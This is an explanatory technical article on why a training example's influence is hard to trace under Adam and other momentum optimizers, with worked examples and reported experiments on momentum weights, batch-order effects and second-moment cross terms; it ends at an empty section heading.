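# Why a training example's influence is hard to trace under Adam and other optimizers with momentum

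## What does tracing a training example's influence mean, and what does Adam remember?

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples, or groups of them, affected a trained model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, describe its aim as finding the examples responsible for a particular behaviour. If those examples are responsible, a model trained without them should no longer show the behaviour. Checking this on a large model takes far too much compute, because every test requires another training run. Researchers therefore estimate influence from the original run, and their estimates depend on the optimizer, the rule that turned examples into changes in the model.

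Most modern neural networks train with Adam or its variant AdamW. Both optimizers combine the gradient of the current data with running averages of earlier gradients, so an example keeps affecting the model's updates after the step that used it.

### From examples to parameter updates

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which form a vector $\theta$. For an example $z$, such as a labelled image or a passage of text, the loss $\ell(\theta, z)$ measures how badly the network does on $z$. The gradient $\nabla \ell(\theta, z)$ lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss.

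Computing the gradient over a whole training set before every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small group of examples instead, the minibatch or simply batch $B_t$, and averages their gradients:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{z \in B_t} g_{t,z}, \qquad g_{t,z} = \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t .$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the parameters just before step $t$, $g_{t,z}$ is a per-example gradient, $g_t$ is the batch gradient and $\eta_t$ is the step size, or learning rate. Steps run from $0$ to $T-1$, and $\theta_T$ is the final model. Some papers sum over the batch instead of averaging and include the division by $|B_t|$ in $\eta_t$, which gives the same update.

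### The AdamW update

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, replaced the raw batch gradient with two running averages:

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1\, m_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2\, v_{t-1} .$$

All operations act on each parameter separately, squaring included. The first moment $m_t$ is a running average of gradients, and the second moment $v_t$ is a running average of their squares. With the default decay rates, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, each step keeps nine tenths of the old $m$ and 99.9% of the old $v$. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small early in training, so Adam rescales them:

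$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^{\,t+1}}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^{\,t+1}} .$$

The AdamW step is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \left( \lambda\,\theta_t + \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon} \right) .$$

The constant $\varepsilon$, by default $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. The weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ pulls every parameter slightly towards zero, and setting it to zero gives plain Adam. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced this separate decay term. Before then, people usually added the decay to the gradient, where division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ weakened it for parameters with large gradients.

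At the first step, $\hat m_0 = g_0$ and $\hat v_0 = g_0^2$, so dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_0}$ makes every parameter with a nonzero gradient move by exactly $\eta_0$, up or down, ignoring $\varepsilon$ and weight decay. Doubling the gradient would therefore leave Adam's first step unchanged, whereas it would double the step under SGD.

Adam's optimizer state consists of $m$, $v$ and the step count. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) combines the two moments with the parameters into a single state $(\theta_t, m_{t-1}, v_{t-1})$, which has three numbers for each model parameter. That state, the step count, the settings and the remaining batches determine the rest of the run, apart from any further randomness in training. Each example's gradient is averaged with the others in its batch, and Adam uses that average to update the running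 averages $m$ and $v$, so neither records what each example contributed.

The indexing above matches that of *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Kingma and Ba instead count steps from 1 and take the gradient at $\theta_{t-1}$, so their $m_1$ is $m_0$ here, and their correction factors have the exponent $t$ rather than $t+1$. Liu and Li also count from 1. Loshchilov and Hutter do not multiply $\lambda$ by the base step size, so their coefficient equals the $\lambda$ above times that step size.

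### Three quantities called influence

A training example's "influence" is only defined once we specify what changes and what stays the same. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide this into three choices: the behaviour to measure, the intervention on the example (such as removing it or giving it extra weight), and the training process that turns the intervention into a different model. They computed the effects of removal and extra weight exactly for a simple logistic regression model that classifies pictures of clothing, and found that the two effects ranked the examples differently. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. For models trained with Adam, three quantities need separate names.

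The *trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect* answers the question of how this particular run would have ended without the example. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, defined an early form of it. They imagine a second run with the same starting parameters and the same batches, minus one example. The second run still divides by the original batch size, so the remaining examples keep their weights. Hara and colleagues drop the example wherever it appears; Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, drop it from one chosen step and replay everything after. Writing $\theta'_T$ for the model at the end of the second run, the effect on a test example is

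$$\ell(\theta'_T, z_{\text{test}}) - \ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}}) .$$

A positive value means that the test loss would have been higher without the example, so the example helped. Ordinary leave-one-out instead retrains on the dataset with the example deleted, and the classical theory assumes that the order of the data does not matter. Influence functions, the best-known shortcut built on that theory, give two identical copies of an example the same score wherever they fall in the run, even though their trajectory-specific effects can differ. Computing those effects exactly requires rerunning training once per example, which Hara and colleagues already found demanding at around a hundred examples.

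A *share in an additive account* answers a bookkeeping question: of the change that training did produce, how much goes to each example? Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, started from the case of one example per step. They credit each example with the fall in test loss over the steps that used it, and the credits sum exactly to the total fall. For minibatches they saw "no obvious way" to divide the change exactly, and they split a linear approximation instead. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, later derived an exact division for AdamW. It writes the final prediction as the initial prediction plus a term for every example at every step, with separate terms for weight decay. (Their $\hat v_{s+1}$ is $\hat v_s$ in the notation above, since it already includes the gradient of step $s$.)

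Even when training examples' shares of influence add up exactly, an example's share is not the effect of removing it. Garima and colleagues give the simplest reason, duplication. Deleting one of several near-identical examples may leave the model almost unchanged, even though the copies together mattered a good deal. Each copy's removal score would then be close to zero, while an additive method would still divide the credit among the copies.

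The *one-step contribution* covers less ground. It estimates how far an example moved the test loss through a single update, with the optimizer state before that update held fixed. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, ask how the test loss would change if an SGD step used only part of its batch. For small steps, an example's contribution is approximately

$$-\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_{\text{test}}) \cdot g_{t,z} .$$

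The dot product is positive when the training example and the test example pull the parameters the same way, so the step lowers the test loss. Under SGD, summing these contributions over the run gives an approximate additive account of influence. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to Adam by fixing $m_{t-1}$ and $v_{t-1}$ while the batch varies. The result covers only step $t$ and leaves out the gradient's later effects through $m$ and $v$, so under Adam an example's one-step contribution differs from its share of the whole run.

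### The direct and the indirect route

Plain SGD offers a simple starting point because its update is a sum of per-example gradients:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \sum_{z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\, g_{t,z} .$$

Removing one term leaves the others unchanged. SGD also carries only the parameters into the next step, so an example's direct contribution ends with the step that used it.

Its effect on training continues. Removing $z$ from step $t$ displaces the parameters by $\delta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|} g_{t,z}$, and the next batch then produces its gradient at a different point. For a small displacement that gradient changes by about $H_{t+1}\delta_{t+1}$, where the Hessian $H_{t+1}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch loss. The SGD step passes the change on, giving $\delta_{t+2} \approx (I - \eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\delta_{t+1}$, with $I$ the identity matrix. Repeating this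 to the end of the run yields the approximation that Hara and colleagues derived:

$$\delta_T \approx (I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\, \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\, g_{t,z} .$$

Each factor describes how one later batch changes the displacement. If the batch's loss curves upwards along the displacement, a modest step shrinks the displacement; if the loss curves downwards, the step enlarges it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a text about quantum computing that appears early in training. The text loses more of its influence on the final model when many similar texts follow than when few do, because the later texts supply much the same content. An example's influence therefore depends on later batches even without momentum, the practice of stepping along a running average of gradients.

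Momentum adds a second way for a training example's influence to spread. Suppose that removing an example $z$ left every later gradient unchanged. Under SGD, every later step would also be unchanged, but under Adam the later steps would still differ because $m$ and $v$ would lack $z$'s contribution. In the *direct route*, the example's own gradient affects its own update and, through the optimizer state, later ones. Its weight in $m$ shrinks at each step. In the *indirect route*, the example changes the parameters, which changes the gradients of later batches. Under Adam, the routes also affect each other, because the changed gradients enter $m$ and $v$.

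A two-step run with a single parameter is enough to show that all these quantities differ. Let example A have the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-10)^2$ and example B the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-4)^2$. Training starts at $\theta_0 = 0$ with step size $0.1$ and uses only A in step 0 and only B in step 1. SGD moves the parameter to $1$ and then to $1.3$. Without A, it would end at $0.4$. Removing A therefore lowers the final parameter by $0.9$, less than the $1$ by which A pushed it, because B's gradient is larger without A and moves the parameter $0.1$ further.

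Now let the optimizer step along $m$ with $\beta_1 = 0.5$, leaving out the second moment, bias correction and weight decay. The parameter moves to $0.5$ and then to $0.925$. Of the $0.425$ in the second step, $0.25$ comes from A's gradient, still present in $m$. Without A the run would end at $0.2$. Measured by the position of the parameter instead of a test loss, A's influence is:

| Optimizer | One-step contribution | Share in the additive account | Leave-one-out effect |
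|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.725 |

The leave-one-out effect is negative because removing A lowers the final parameter. With momentum, the three quantities have different sizes, and all of them are correct.

This simple arithmetic would no longer hold with the second moment included. Deng and colleagues stress that AdamW's update, unlike SGD's, is not linear in the gradient, because the squared gradient is in the denominator. Removing one example from a batch therefore changes the scaling of all the others.

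Ding and colleagues estimated the value of each training example under SGD and again under Adam, using the same architecture and dataset, by retraining on random subsets. The two sets of values hardly correlated, with a Pearson coefficient of about 0.06. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since values estimated by retraining are unstable when training is random, as Wang and colleagues warn in their work on Shapley values. Still, the result is a reason to doubt scores derived for SGD when the model was trained with Adam.

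The purpose of such scores determines which quantity people need. To debug a dataset, they need the effects of removing examples. Hara and colleagues looked for harmful examples whose deletion would make a model more accurate, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses attribution to trace degraded safety back to training data. To pay data owners, people need credits that add up to a total. To choose data during training, they may need only short-term effects. Deng and colleagues score candidate examples by their estimated effect on validation loss a few steps later.

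## How does the first moment carry an example's gradient into later updates?

Each batch gradient enters Adam's first moment with a small weight, which shrinks by the same factor at every later step. Treating all gradients as fixed vectors isolates this direct route into later updates. *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2025) gives this simplification some support. For optimizers whose updates depend on past parameters, it replaces the past parameters with the current ones. Because the memory fades quickly, this changes each update only by an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate.

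### Geometric weights

Substituting the formula for $m_{s-1}$ into the formula for $m_s$, and repeating this back to the start of training, gives

$$m_s = (1-\beta_1)\sum_{i=0}^{s} \beta_1^{\,s-i}\, g_i .$$

The gradient from step $i$ has weight $(1-\beta_1)\beta_1^{\,s-i}$ in the first moment at step $s$. Since $g_i$ is an average over the batch, each example's gradient has $1/|B_i|$ of that weight. If the example returns in a later pass through the data, its new gradient has its own weight, which decays in the same way.

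With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and over an endless run they would add up to one. After $n$ steps, counting the example's own, the total is $1 - 0.9^n$:

| Steps that have used the gradient | Weight in the latest step | Total weight so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.090 | 19% |
| 7 | 0.053 | 52% |
| 22 | 0.011 | 90% |
| 44 | 0.001 | 99% |

The same formula gives each batch's weight in a single update. Well into training, the current batch supplies a tenth of the weight in $m$ and earlier batches supply the rest. A method that credits each update to the current batch therefore assigns most of the weight to the wrong batch.

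For training runs that saved only some of their checkpoints, Eichin and colleagues suggest computing a batch's contribution at its own step, then using the geometric sum to scale it up by the weight it keeps over the steps in between. They did not apply this rescaling in their experiments on a large language model.

*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the fading by its half-life, the number of steps after which a gradient's weight has halved. For $\beta_1 = 0.9$ this is about 6.6 steps. The paper converts the half-life to tokens, the word fragments that language models read, by multiplying it by the number of tokens in a batch. One of the paper's models was trained on 600 million tokens in sequences of 512, with batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. The half-life is about 3,400 tokens at the smallest batch size and about 14 million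 at the largest. So at the same $\beta_1$, an example's gradient can share its updates with a handful of later examples or with tens of thousands, depending on the batch size.

Keeping the half-life at a fixed number of examples requires a different decay rate for each batch size. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) gives the conversion $\beta' = \beta^{B'/B}$ for a change of batch size from $B$ to $B'$, so doubling the batch size would change a decay rate of 0.9 to 0.81. Marek and colleagues recommend such a conversion for $\beta_2$, but they found that $\beta_1 = 0.9$ worked well at every batch size, so practitioners have little reason to change $\beta_1$.

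### Bias correction and the learning rate

Leaving aside the division by $\sqrt{\hat v_s} + \varepsilon$, the gradient from step $i$ enters the parameter update at step $s$ with the coefficient

$$\alpha_{s,i} = \eta_s\, \frac{(1-\beta_1)\,\beta_1^{\,s-i}}{1-\beta_1^{\,s+1}} ,$$

which Eichin and colleagues use in their exact division of AdamW's training. The denominator is the bias correction. As Kingma and Ba derived, the weights in $m_s$ add up to only $1-\beta_1^{\,s+1}$, and dividing by this total makes them add up to one.

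The correction gives the earliest batches extra weight. In the first step, $g_0$ has a weight of 1 instead of 0.1. In the second step, $g_0$ has a weight of 0.47 and $g_1$ has 0.53. If the learning rate is constant, the first batch's weights add up to about 3 over the whole run, compared with 1 for a batch in the middle. The excess falls to about 6% for the batch at step 20 and 0.2% for the batch at step 50. Many runs also begin with a learning rate near zero and raise it gradually, which makes the first steps small in absolute terms.

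Momentum also changes which learning rates apply to an example. SGD multiplies a gradient only by the learning rate of its own step. Adam applies most of the gradient in later steps, each at its own learning rate, so a falling learning rate reduces the gradient's total effect. For example, a batch with 22 steps left, including its own, receives 90% of its full weight if the learning rate is constant. If the learning rate instead falls linearly and would reach zero one step after the end of training, the batch receives only 63% of the full weight it would have at the learning rate of its own step.

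SGD with momentum often adds each new gradient to the buffer at full strength, whereas Adam first multiplies it by $1-\beta_1$. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) added up the coefficients of a single batch gradient under the SGD rule. They found that the total approaches $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ over many steps, where $\gamma$ is the momentum coefficient. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is ten times the nominal learning rate. Adam's factor of $1-\beta_1$ cancels this gain, so its total approaches $\eta$ over many steps.

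### Examples near the end of training

That assumption fails for the last few dozen batches. Number the batches in a window of $K$ consecutive steps from $r=1$ to $r=K$. The batch at position $r$ enters its own step with weight $1-\beta_1$, the next with $(1-\beta_1)\beta_1$, and so on until step $K$. Its weight in the parameters at the end of the window, or endpoint weight, is

$$\sum_{t=r}^{K} (1-\beta_1)\,\beta_1^{\,t-r} = 1-\beta_1^{\,K-r+1} .$$

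If training stops at step $K$ and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the last batch has an endpoint weight of 0.1 and the one before it 0.19. The rest of each batch's weight is still in $m$, but no further step uses it. In the earlier two-step run with $\beta_1 = 0.5$, example A pushed the parameter by 0.75 because its endpoint weight was $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$ and its gradient times the learning rate was 1.

Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, extended the formula to AdamW by including the bias correction. If the optimizer has already taken $s$ steps when the window begins, the endpoint weight is

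$$W_r = (1-\beta_1)\sum_{t=r}^{K} \frac{\beta_1^{\,t-r}}{1-\beta_1^{\,s+t}} .$$

For $K=16$, $\beta_1=0.9$ and a clock of $s=100$, the weight falls from 0.815 at the first position to 0.100 at the last. The bias correction has almost no effect at this clock value, so $1-\beta_1^{\,K-r+1}$ gives the same weights to three decimals. Two examples with identical gradients can therefore differ about eightfold in their direct effect on the parameters, solely because of their positions in the window.

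The difference is temporary if training continues. With fixed gradients and a constant learning rate, each further step applies more of the late batches' missing weight, and the gap between any two positions is multiplied by $\beta_1$. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, about a tenth of the gap remains after 22 more steps. Position therefore matters most for the final batches of a run, or for those just before an evaluated checkpoint.

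A low endpoint weight also does not make a late example unimportant, because few later batches remain to wear down its effect.

### Why the order of the data changes the result

Researchers can test the effect of unequal weights by training on the same batches in a different order, which should lead to a different model even over a window so short that the gradients barely change.

Under SGD with fixed gradients, order has no effect at all. The parameters move by $-\eta$ times the sum of the gradients, and the sum is the same in any order. Real gradients do depend on the parameters, but over a short window the parameters move by an amount proportional to $\eta$. The gradients then change by an amount proportional to $\eta$ too, and multiplying by the learning rate makes the effect on the endpoint proportional to $\eta^2$. For two batches A and B with Hessians $H_A$ and $H_B$,

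$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B) ,$$

where $\theta_{AB}$ is the endpoint when A comes first.

With momentum, the batch that comes first has an endpoint weight of $1-\beta_1^2$ and the other has $1-\beta_1$. Swapping them no longer cancels, and the difference is proportional to $\eta$ itself:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx -\eta\,\beta_1(1-\beta_1)\,(g_A - g_B) .$$

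The same two-step run illustrates both cases. With A first, SGD ended at 1.3 and SGD with momentum at 0.925. With B first, they end at 1.36 and 0.79. Halving the learning rate divides the gap between the two orders by four under SGD, but only by about two with momentum:

| Optimizer | Gap at $\eta = 0.1$ | Gap at $\eta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.060 | 0.015 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.135 | 0.071 |

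Sweeney proves the general result for a window of fixed length. If the optimizer's state advances at the same rate per step whatever the learning rate, as $m$, $v$ and the step count do in Adam, then

$$\theta_K = \theta_0 + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{K} U_t + O(\eta^2) .$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the parameters at the start of the window, and $U_t$ is the direction the optimizer would take at step $t$ if every gradient were evaluated at $\theta_0$. $O(\eta^2)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $\eta^2$. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the gradients for SGD, but it usually does for an optimizer with memory, so reordering them changes the endpoint by an amount of order $\eta$.

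"Usually" is necessary because the first-order difference can vanish, for instance when the batches have identical gradients. The theorem covers the full AdamW update, including the second moment, as long as $\hat v$ stays bounded away from zero, where its square root has no finite slope. It describes how the difference scales with the learning rate $\eta$, and a difference of order $\eta$ can still be small.

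### Tests on language models

Sweeney tested the theorem by fine-tuning language models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one experiment, a model trained on eight batches from one domain, such as mathematics, then eight from another, such as computer code, and a second run reversed the order. Sweeney repeated this at five learning rates on Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, two open models with about a billion parameters each, and measured what power of $\eta$ the gap between the two orders followed. Under SGD the power was 2.01 and 1.96 on the two models, close to the predicted 2. Under AdamW it was 0.91 and 0.92, close to the predicted 1. In a further test on Pythia-1B, SGD with momentum had a power of 0.998, so momentum is enough to produce the effect without Adam's scaling of each parameter.

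A replay test measured the effect over many orderings. Comparing learning rates is awkward if each run first trains at its own rate, because the runs then reach different models with different gradients. Sweeney avoided this by training Pythia-1B once, copying the parameters together with the optimizer state, and starting every run from that copy. Each run used the same 16 batches in a different order, on software that reproduced every calculation bit for bit. The variance of the outcome across orderings should grow with the square of the gap, so theory predicts an exponent of 2 for optimizers with memory and 4 for SGD. The measured slopes, on logarithmic scales, were:

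| Optimizer | Predicted slope | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2 | 1.83 |
| SGD with momentum | 2 | 2.00 |
| SGD | 4 | 4.00 |

Sweeney attributes AdamW's small shortfall to the changing second moment. The experiment isolates the optimizer well, but it used only one model and one pair of domains. In a broader sweep, where each run did train at its own learning rate first, AdamW's slope was only 1.20. Correcting for gradient differences between the resulting models raised it to 1.86.

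Another control kept the momentum but tied its decay to the learning rate, with $\beta = e^{-a\eta}$ for a constant $a$, and adjusted the bias correction to match. In this *matched-clock* optimizer, a smaller learning rate means a longer memory in steps. The gap between batch orders then grew as the learning rate to the power 1.97, as under SGD. At Sweeney's setting of $a = 52.36$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the decay rate is about 0.997, and 16 steps apply only 4% of the first batch's weight and 0.3% of the last batch's. The difference in weight between positions is proportional to $\eta$, which adds a second factor of $\eta$ to the gap. The control shows that batch order has a first-order effect in $\eta$ under Adam because Adam's decay rates stay fixed when the learning rate changes, and that a momentum buffer alone is not sufficient to produce this effect.

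The endpoint weights also predict which orderings help. Let $g_E$ be the gradient of the loss on some evaluation data, and let $P_0$ stand for dividing each parameter's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon$, fixed at its value at the start of the window. A batch at position $r$ then changes the evaluation loss by about

$$-\eta\, W_r\; g_E \cdot (P_0\, g_r) .$$

Sweeney describes this as a way to include position in attribution. The formula multiplies the batch's alignment with the evaluation data by the weight of its place in the window. In four AdamW settings with 64 orderings each, correlations between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. The formula was better at ranking the orderings than at predicting the size of the differences, since the slopes between predicted and actual values were 0.62 to 0.80 instead of 1. Sweeney did not test the formula against the removal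 of single examples.

The results for other optimizers with momentum were less clear. Muon, which reshapes the momentum of each weight matrix before stepping, had a variance slope of 1.56, closer to the prediction for optimizers with memory. Lion, which uses only the signs of a momentum average, had a slope of 2.87 with an interval from 2.31 to 3.94, which is inconclusive. Neither update is smooth enough for the theorem to apply.

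In *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) tested the effect of resetting the momentum buffer partway through training. Using SGD with momentum, they trained two copies of an image classifier for a few steps on differently altered versions of the same pictures, then trained both for a few steps on a common second batch. In 35 of 50 set-ups, the common batch amplified the earlier difference, moving the two models' predictions further apart to a statistically significant degree. When they reset the buffer before the second stage, this happened in 22 set-ups, and in 14 of the 50 the reset turned growth into shrinkage or the reverse. The effect was also larger where the buffer pointed in the same direction as the next gradient. Resetting the buffer closes the direct route but leaves the parameters different, so the cases where the difference still grew are what one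 would expect from the indirect route.

### Order noise in a fine-tuning comparison

The order of training examples can affect results enough to mislead someone comparing two datasets. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 AdamW steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one split 50/50 and the other 70/30, with 25 random orders for each. The table gives the average difference in loss on held-out text, the standard deviation due to order, and how often comparing one run from each mixture gave a difference with the opposite sign to the average.

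| Learning rate | Average difference in loss | Standard deviation from order | Opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | +0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | +0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% |

At the highest learning rate, a researcher who ran each mixture once would have picked the wrong one almost half the time. By Sweeney's rule, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% significance level requires about $15.7\,(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ orders for each mixture, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation from order. If the averages in the table are the true differences, the rule requires roughly 8, 65 and 175 orders. Sweeney ran 25, which was enough only at the lowest learning rate, so the change of sign in the last row may be noise.

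Sweeney chose two mixtures that were almost equally good, so most practical comparisons should be more reliable than this one. The experiment also had no SGD runs for comparison, so we don't know how much of the noise came from momentum. If the gradients were fixed, only the order of the last few dozen batches would still matter after 512 steps, so earlier differences must have persisted by changing later gradients.

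### How far the formulas reach

Sweeney's results hold within a short window that starts from a known optimizer state. As the window gets longer, the neglected changes in the gradients become as large as the direct effect of position. The coefficient of the curvature correction grows about twentyfold relative to the first-order coefficient between windows of 16 and 64 steps. The estimated correction was smaller than the first-order effect in only 65 of 192 measurements on ten models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. In those 65, it correlated at 0.80 with the first-order calculation's actual error. The correlation disappeared where the correction was at least five times the first-order effect.

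Extending the analysis to a full run requires further assumptions. Sweeney estimates that if each window has its own random order, the effects of $N$ windows add up like a random walk, in proportion to $\eta\sqrt{N}$. If every window repeats the same pattern, such as mathematics always before code, the effects could grow in proportion to $\eta N$. This faster growth requires the effects to persist to the end of training and not average out. At a constant learning rate, the direct route alone would not produce such effects, because the steps after each window apply the rest of the weight due to its late batches.

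Unlike the theorem, the closed formula for $W_r$ also assumes that the scaling by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ stays fixed throughout the window. Sweeney compared the formula with a full replay of AdamW that kept the gradients fixed but let $v$ change. The median discrepancy over the 192 measurements was 4.4%, but in about a fifth of them it was 25% or more.

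## Why can the second moment not be divided among examples?

In the first moment, every example's gradient is a separate term with its own weight. The second moment $v$ averages squares, and squaring a batch gradient multiplies different examples' gradients together. Substituting back to the start of training, as for $m$, gives

$$v_s = (1-\beta_2)\sum_{i=0}^{s} \beta_2^{\,s-i}\, g_i^2 .$$

This sum still separates one batch from another. The difficulty lies inside each batch, where for a single parameter

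$$g_i^2 = \frac{1}{|B_i|^2}\left(\sum_{z} g_{i,z}^2 + \sum_{z \neq z'} g_{i,z}\, g_{i,z'}\right) .$$

The products in the second sum are the cross terms. A batch of 64 examples has 64 squares and 2,016 pairs.

### A batch of two

Take one parameter and two examples, A with gradient 3 and B with gradient −1. Their mean is 1, and its square is

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 2.25 + 0.25 - 1.5 .$$

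The 2.25 depends only on A and the 0.25 only on B. The cross term, −1.5, exists because A and B shared a batch and is negative because their gradients had opposite signs, so it belongs to neither alone. If B's gradient had also been 3, the cross term would have been +4.5.

A convention can still split the cross term. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives each member the average of what it adds to every possible subgroup of the others. It halves the cross term, giving A 1.5 and B −0.5. These shares add up to 1, but B's share of a squared number is negative, and neither share equals the effect of removing that example. If the divisor stays at 2, removing A lowers the square by 0.75, to 0.25, and removing B raises it by 1.25, to 2.25.

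How much the cross terms matter depends on the noise in the gradients. Suppose the examples in a batch of size $B$ have independent gradients with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The squared batch gradient then averages $\mu^2 + \sigma^2/B$, as *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) notes. The cross terms contribute $(1-1/B)\,\mu^2$ of this average. If the mean is close to zero, the cross terms largely cancel over many batches, and with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ they typically amount to about 3% of $v$.

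The cross terms that involve a single example do not cancel this way. When the mean gradient is zero, they are typically about $2\sqrt{B-1}$ times as large as the example's own square, or about 16 times in a batch of 64. So $v$ can be close to a sum of separate squares even though one example's effect on it depends mostly on the rest of the batch.

### Different answers for the same update

Now let A and B form the first batch of an Adam run, with $\varepsilon = 0$ and no weight decay. Since Adam's first step depends only on the sign of the batch gradient, the update is

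$$-\eta\,\frac{g_0}{|g_0|} = -\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g_0) = -\eta .$$

*MineGrad* (2026), which studies how an attacker can reconstruct private training text from shared model updates, uses the same formula with $\varepsilon$ in the denominator. How much of this update comes from each example?

| Definition | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive share, with the denominator taken as given | $-1.5\eta$ | $+0.5\eta$ | $-\eta$ |
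| Update with the example minus update without it | $-2\eta$ | $0$ | $-2\eta$ |
| First-order derivative | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

The additive account keeps the denominator Adam used, $\sqrt{\hat v_0} = 1$, and splits only the numerator. Eichin and colleagues do this at every step of their exact division, leaving $v$ undivided. This shows which gradients pushed the parameter, and how far, at the scale set by that denominator.

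Asking what Adam would have done without an example is different from asking for the example's share of the update. Without A, the batch gradient is −0.5 and the update is $+\eta$, so A's presence made a difference of $-2\eta$. Without B, the gradient is 1.5 and the update is still $-\eta$, so B's presence made no difference. These differences are leave-one-out effects on the parameter, with the sign reversed to make them comparable with the shares. They don't add up to the update of $-\eta$ because removing A also changes the scale that Adam applies to B.

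The derivative measures the effect of giving an example slightly more or less weight. Deng and colleagues' formula for it has one term for the first moment and one for the second. For A these are $-1.5\eta$ and $+1.5\eta$, which cancel because more weight on A raises the numerator and the denominator in the same proportion. The additive share is the first term alone. The derivative of zero is correct for small changes, since A's weight could fall by almost two thirds without altering the update. Below a third of its full weight, the batch gradient changes sign and the update reverses, which a derivative taken at full weight does not show.

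Even two additive methods can disagree. The Shapley value, applied to the update itself, happens to match the shares in the table, $-1.5\eta$ and $+0.5\eta$. If A's gradient were 30 instead of 3, the shares in the table would become about $-1.03\eta$ and $+0.03\eta$, but the Shapley values would stay the same because Adam's update depends only on signs here.

The first step is an extreme case, because a single batch supplies all of $\hat v$. Later in training, the effect of a small gradient change through $v$, relative to its effect through $m$ in the same update, has the size

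$$\frac{1-\beta_2}{1-\beta_1}\cdot\frac{|g_t\,\hat m_t|}{\hat v_t} .$$

If $g_t$ and $\hat m_t$ are both about as large as $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, this is 1% at Adam's default settings but 50% with $\beta_2 = 0.95$. Ding and colleagues have some evidence that the start of training is the hardest part. Their fast scoring method leaves out how $v$ responds to the current example, which makes the score linear in that example's gradient. Its scores correlated at 0.98 with the full calculation in their main test, but at only 0.75 for 50 examples scored during the first ten steps.

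### How long a square stays in $v$

A small effect on one update can still matter if it lasts. After $n$ steps, a squared gradient keeps a fraction $\beta_2^{\,n}$ of its original weight in $v$, so its half-life is $\ln 0.5/\ln \beta_2$ steps:

| Decay rate | Weight at its own step | Half-life in steps | Steps until 90% has faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_1 = 0.9$ | 0.1 | 7 | 22 |
| $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | 0.05 | 14 | 45 |
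| $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | 0.001 | 693 | 2,300 |

Deng and colleagues set $\beta_2$ to 0.95 for small classifiers of handwritten digits and to 0.999 for fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B. The fine-tuning run had 512 examples in batches of eight, so it lasted only 64 steps. At the last step, the first batch's squared gradient still had 94% of its original weight.

In a run that short, bias correction makes $\hat v$ almost a plain average of all the squared batch gradients so far. The first batch has all the weight in $\hat v$ at the first step, half at the second and about a hundredth at the hundredth. Its weight is therefore far above the nominal 0.001 for most of the run, and every batch still contributes to $v$ when training ends.

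### How one example rescales the updates of others

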